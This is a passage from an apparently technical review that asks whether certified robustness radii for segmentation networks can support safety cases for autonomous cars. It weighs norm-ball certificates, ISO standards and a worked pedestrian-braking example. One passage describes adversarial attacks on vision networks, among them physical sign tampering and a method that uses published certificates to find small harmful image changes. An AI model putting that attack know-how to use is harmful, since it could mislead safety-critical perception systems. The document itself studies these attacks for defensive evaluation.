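Each certificate remains valid because it concerns one particular network, so one could certify several networks and install the best. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning on the test images, and that a network that scores well by luck may not keep doing so. When they split the test images into halves, the scores on one half predicted those on the other well for digits but poorly for Mars, where the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The spread would probably differ for large segmentation networks, and ten small networks cannot show by how much. Still, a lead of one or two points on Cityscapes from a single trained network is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

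### Wording that stays within the proof

Ghalan and colleagues use "certified" to mean that a bound stayed under a threshold. They write that their certificates "do not approve a vehicle for road use" and can be part of a safety case but cannot replace one. These few lines prevent the most likely misreading of the word.

Other recent papers say plainly which guarantee they lack. *LipSSD* (2026) describes an object detector with Lipschitz-constrained parts that resists attacks better in tests. Its appendix notes that the work "does not provide a certified detector in this sense" and that formal verification does not yet extend to large detection models. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), which studies segmentation networks, says its method "does not provide deterministic guarantees" but offers probabilistic ones where exact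 methods would take too much computation.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that computes a range certain to contain a camera's position and orientation relative to a known object, such as a stop sign. The range typically widens as the image gets noisier. The introduction calls this work "an important step toward the deployment of autonomous agents in safety-critical domains". That sentence appears next to the list of results, but it is closer to motivation than to evidence because no experiment could refute it. A reader can, however, test the claim that the method gives tight ranges on synthetic and real images.

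Massena and colleagues distinguish accuracy from stability, which the term "certified accuracy" combines. Certifying accuracy requires the true label of every pixel, which is available for a test set but not for a frame from a moving car. For use on the road, they propose a certificate of stability, which guarantees only that a given share of the predicted labels would stay the same, right or wrong. They also word a certificate as a guarantee that an attacker with a certain perturbation budget cannot push the error rate above a stated value. In their example, a network marks polyps in images from inside the body. At a radius of 0.1, it is guaranteed to miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

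Worded the same way, their Cityscapes result would be that an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 cannot bring this network's average pixel accuracy on the test images below 81.80%.

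## Whether a small certified ball can support a claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each piece of evidence has to support a claim, so a developer who wants to include a certified radius of 0.17 has to decide which claim it supports.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) use the term "pointwise robustness" for what a certificate proves about a single image. They "fail to see the claim" that it could support in the safety assurance of an autonomous system.

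### Perception has no specification

Formal proof works well when engineers can write down what a system should do. ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, already existed as a large table that maps sensor measurements to turning advice. When researchers trained a neural network for the same job, they could state the right advice for whole ranges of measurements and check the network against it.

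A driving camera has no such table, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Pointwise robustness avoids this problem by starting from one image with a known label and requiring the same label for every nearby image. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary. They add that nobody can list in advance all the images a camera will deliver, so proofs about chosen images don't cover future ones.

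In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) agree that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. They see this as a reason to use norm balls, since a program can at least check the distance between two images. If a second neural network judged whether the images were similar, an attacker might fool both networks at once.

But perturbations can also be described formally by fog strength or camera angle, and certificates exist for both. Mangal and colleagues count this kind of work in favour of norm balls, because researchers often put the physical quantity, such as a rotation angle, inside a norm ball and reuse the same mathematics. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it does little to support a safety case that contains a radius of 0.17 in pixel values, because a ball of rotation angles covers different images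 from a ball of pixel values.

### Attackers who would stay inside the ball

Certificates usually assume an attacker who takes a given image and changes it by less than a fixed amount. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to work under such a rule, and found no compelling case that required an indistinguishable change. They did find many attackers with other constraints. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, and a spammer has to deliver the advertisement, but neither has to make the change invisible. Subtlety can help an attacker deny the attack or use it for longer, but if a subtle change fails, a visible one may still work.

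Gilmer and colleagues' main driving example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants a car to miss one can cover it with a bag or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a sign classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

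Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed attacker is both too weak, because real attackers do not obey the limit, and too strong, because the attacker needs complete control over the network's input. On a driving camera, such an attacker would have taken over the video signal and could replace the whole picture, but would keep the change within a radius of 0.17 for no obvious reason.

Their reply on accuracy is more theoretical. If images with different labels always lie at least two radii apart, there is a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. They concede that training may not find it. On Cityscapes, training with noise made HRNet considerably less accurate.

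Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that cites security as its motivation. A developer could avoid this criticism by using the certificate to argue for safety against accidental disturbances, such as noise and weather, instead of attacks. The certified ball would then have to be large enough to contain those disturbances.

### Invisible changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues mainly defend robustness in a norm ball as a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters, and this defence does not need a realistic attacker either. People do not change their judgement of a picture because of a difference they cannot see. A network whose output changes because of one must rely on something irrelevant, like a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball beside it. The network may then also fail when nobody is attacking it.

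This is a convincing reason to search for failures, but the search does not require a certificate. One harmful invisible change is enough to show that a network fails the requirement, whereas a missing certificate may only mean that the proof was too loose. A certificate would be needed to show that the network passes, but a radius of 0.17 is too small for that and covers only a small part of even this minimum requirement. Brightening a frame by one grey level, which nobody would notice, takes it far outside the ball. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about certificates in general, which are often so small that imperceptible attacks remain possible outside them.

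Mangal and colleagues also list side benefits of local robustness, including better generalisation, decisions that are easier to interpret, and better handling of unfamiliar data. The benefit closest to a safety case comes from a study they cite on control systems that use cameras. Networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust, and this accuracy allowed stronger formal guarantees for the whole system.

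These are empirical findings about particular networks. Robustness to small attacks is only weakly linked to driving well in bad weather. A developer who expects one of these benefits can measure it on their own network, and that measurement would be better evidence than the radius.

### An end to the contest between attack and defence

Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together found 18 proposed defences weaker than first reported. Certificates are meant to stop this from recurring. Mangal and colleagues prove that, across a population of images, the share a network labels correctly and certifiably is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack within the radius, provided that no such attack changes the true label.

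A certificate covers every perturbation inside the ball, which is an advantage over testing with known attacks, since such tests can only give an upper limit on robustness. But the guarantee doesn't extend outside the ball. An attacker who can rotate the picture or add a sticker can ignore the certificate, and Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works.

They also fear that the word "guarantee" will make users careless about other protection, and they call the result "security theater". They answer the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement by arguing that a false sense of security can lead people to neglect better measures. They offer no experiment to support this prediction about behaviour. A safety case reduces the danger of false security if its reviewers require the developer to write down every assumption.

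### Certificates on attacked images

Cullen and colleagues' more technical objection is that an attacked image can have a certificate too. For example, the toy network from the beginning answers "bottom" with an L2 radius of 10 grey levels. If an attacker brightens both top values by 10 and darkens both bottom values by 10, the rows swap sums, and the network answers "top" with the same radius. Someone who receives only the altered image cannot tell from the certificate that it was attacked.

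A network can be certified without having learned anything. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote on every image. With noise of σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula gives this classifier a certified radius of 0.17 everywhere. SegCertify reached the same radius on full-size street scenes with the same noise.

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to imply the opposite. Suppose a program answers only if it can certify the received image at a given radius, and the attacker's change is no larger than that radius. The original image then lies inside the certified ball around the received one, so both have the same label. An image that passes the check therefore cannot be the result of an attack that changed the label.

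The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. In the toy example, the attacker's change has a norm of 20, twice the certified radius of 10. The balls around the original and altered images have different labels, so they cannot overlap, and no smaller change could have produced a wrong answer with that radius. The same reasoning applies to any network. If a pixel's correct label is certified at 0.17, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.34 to get a wrong label certified at the same radius. The black-to-white sticker at 20 m has a norm of 17.3, about 50 times that minimum.

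Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker keeps within the radius, but add that the label may still be wrong. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone can rely on the attacker to stay within the radius, and nobody enforces that limit on a public road.

Publishing certificates can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, tested on small images and ImageNet photographs, that uses certified radii to skip the region where a certificate rules out success. Once the attack finds an altered image that the model gets wrong, it uses the certificate around that image to move back towards the original without losing the error. It produced very small harmful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. The paper advises developers to keep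 certificates confidential, which could conflict with sharing evidence openly in a safety case. The advice matters less for sticker attacks, which do not need the smallest possible change.

### Robustness in the standards

A standard could set a radius or require developers to justify the one they choose. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a methodology for formal proofs about neural networks, ties robustness to the "domain", the set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. It requires that a domain "be determined by a set of attributes which are clearly defined" and recommends that developers also put bounds on those attributes when they specify robustness. Its example for a self-driving vehicle includes weather, pollution and lighting, much the same conditions that the car industry lists in an operational design domain.

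The clause on domains thus points towards perturbation sets based on real conditions. However, it sets no radius and does not require a developer to justify one from the operational design domain. A norm ball could arguably satisfy its wording, because the examples of attributes include "the intensity of some pixels". A developer could name pixel values as the attributes and 0.17 as the bound without mentioning weather.

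The standard is clearer about the limits of such a proof, stating that guarantees around a test image "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, a developer has to express a stability property, either with a fixed threshold or as a search for the largest stable domain. A certified radius can be the result of that search. But the standard's introductory example is whether the label changes when someone modifies an arbitrary pixel, and none of the Cityscapes radii covers an arbitrary change to even one colour pixel.

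Other standards define robustness more broadly. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) quotes a draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, which defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". The survey also describes DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification that separates adversarial robustness from robustness to corrupted data, and places geometric changes such as shifts and rotations in the latter category. Under this division, a norm-ball certificate is evidence of adversarial robustness, and a developer needs separate evidence for noise, blur and camera movement.

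Three standards deal more directly with vehicles. Ghalan and colleagues describe ISO 21448 as covering hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. By that description, it applies to a network that misses a pedestrian in fog while the camera and computer work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600 extends it to autonomous products. Ghalan and colleagues say that these standards depend on developers being able to list what may go wrong, which is especially hard for networks that steer directly from a camera image. Their account is too brief to establish whether any of the three prescribes a radius. Even if one does, a reviewer can ask why the developer chose a radius of 0.17, because a safety case is an argument.

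### A worked argument for a pedestrian camera

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a car stops in time for a pedestrian standing in its lane, anywhere in its operational design domain and despite disturbances to the camera image. The car drives at 50 km/h, and its camera has the same resolution and lens as the Cityscapes camera. The evidence includes a stored frame showing a pedestrian 40 m ahead. SegCertify has certified most of the frame's labels at an L2 radius of 0.17.

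The other numbers in this example are assumptions. The brakes respond after half a second and slow the car by 6 m/s², so it needs 23 m to stop. At 40 m from the pedestrian, it has 17 m, or 1.2 seconds, to spare. The pedestrian fills about 99 by 28 pixels, or roughly 2,800. The planner brakes if at least 1,000 pixels in the lane are labeled "person", and SegCertify has certified that label for 1,900 of the pedestrian's pixels.

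| Link in the argument | Does the certificate supply it? |
|---|---|
| No change within the radius alters a certified label in this frame | Yes, with at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate |
| At least 1,000 pixels keep the label "person" | Yes, for changes within the radius |
| These labels are correct | No, a human annotator does |
| The car runs the network that the developer certified | No |
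| Disturbances on the road stay within the radius | No, and for common disturbances this is false |
| The certified frames represent the operational design domain | No |
| The labels make the car stop in time | No |

With 1,900 certified pixels, the planner's condition holds for every image in the ball, because SegCertify guarantees each pixel separately. The whole-image certificate that Massena and colleagues use guarantees too little for people.

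An annotator can confirm that the stored frame is correctly labelled as showing a person. The developer also has to assume that no change within the radius removes the person from the picture. That assumption is safe here, because a change of norm 0.17 could erase a figure of 2,800 pixels only if the figure's brightness differed from the background by less than half a grey level. No annotator checks the label on the road, so there the certificate shows only that the label is stable.

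The certificate can support a safety case only if the car runs the network that was certified. That is the smoothed network, which took 93 seconds per frame, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 1.3 km. The guarantee doesn't cover the unsmoothed network. A Lipschitz-constrained network is fast enough, but its guarantee for people is again weak.

The argument fails on physical coverage. Camera noise, a sticker and a one-pixel image shift each exceed the certified radius by a factor of about a hundred or more, and all of them can occur in ordinary city driving. The claim needs every link in the argument, so good evidence for the others cannot make up for missing physical coverage. The developer could limit the claim to disturbances within the 0.17 radius, but it would then cover almost nothing that happens to a camera. It would be better to replace the ball, for example with the bound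 for random noise or a certificate over fog strength, and to justify each replacement with measurements from the roads where the car will drive.

Mangal and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, relates a test-set score to the score on the population the test set came from. SegCertify's certified accuracy of 88% comes from 100 images. If these were a random sample, the inequality would give a certified accuracy of at least 76% for the population, with 95% confidence. Narrowing that 12-point margin to 2 points would take about 3,700 images and four days of computation. Even then, the result would apply only to scenes like those in the sample. An average over all pixels can also hide poor results for pedestrians.

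**Effect on braking.** The threshold of 1,000 pixels, the delay and the brakes each need their own evidence. On a wet road where the car decelerates at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 m to stop, and the time to spare falls from 1.2 to 0.65 seconds, but the certificate for the stored frame stays the same. A braking system would need a calculation like the one Ghalan and colleagues made for steering, and test drives to check it.

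### Claims that a small radius can support

Bloomfield and colleagues are right about claims like this one. A small radius can still support more modest claims about software or development, if those claims are useful in the safety case.

One such claim concerns rounding, which may differ between two versions of the preprocessing software. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, storing them in the usual 32-bit format changes each by at most about 0.00000003. Over a full frame, the norm of this error is at most 0.000075, more than 2,000 times smaller than a radius of 0.17. The certificate therefore proves that this rounding cannot change a certified label in that frame. With a 16-bit format, the norm could be as large as 0.61, so the developer would have to measure the actual difference.

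The proof covers rounding in the input but not in the network's own calculations, and it does not rule out software faults. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a robotics system in which an invalid number in the code could cause uncontrolled acceleration. For such faults they recommend static analysis, which examines code without running it.

Certificates can also help a developer choose between two networks. The claim would be that one network keeps more pixels provably correct than the other at this radius. The comparison is fair if both use the same images, radius and method of proof. Otherwise, one network may score higher only because its proof method suits it better. Certified scores can also vary widely with the random seed, so the developer should train each design several times before preferring one.

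Certified pixel counts can similarly be used to check a network after retraining. Suppose an updated network still labels 2,500 of the pedestrian's 2,800 pixels correctly, but the number of certified pixels falls from 1,900 to 900. An ordinary accuracy test would show no change, but the lower certified count would mean that the labels have become less stable or harder to certify. That does not prove the update unsafe, but it is a reason to investigate before releasing it. The developer can set the threshold for investigating by retraining the old design several times and recording how much the count varies by chance.

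The fourth use is a monitor in the moving car, which treats a frame with more caution when the network cannot certify the frame's labels. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend safety monitors in general, so that a vehicle depends less on any single network. Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable information that certification methods currently give users. Mangal and colleagues caution that a failed check guarantees nothing and that an attacker can cause one. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer would have to show on driving images that uncertified labels are wrong more often than certified ones, and that the car does not brake needlessly every time the check fails.
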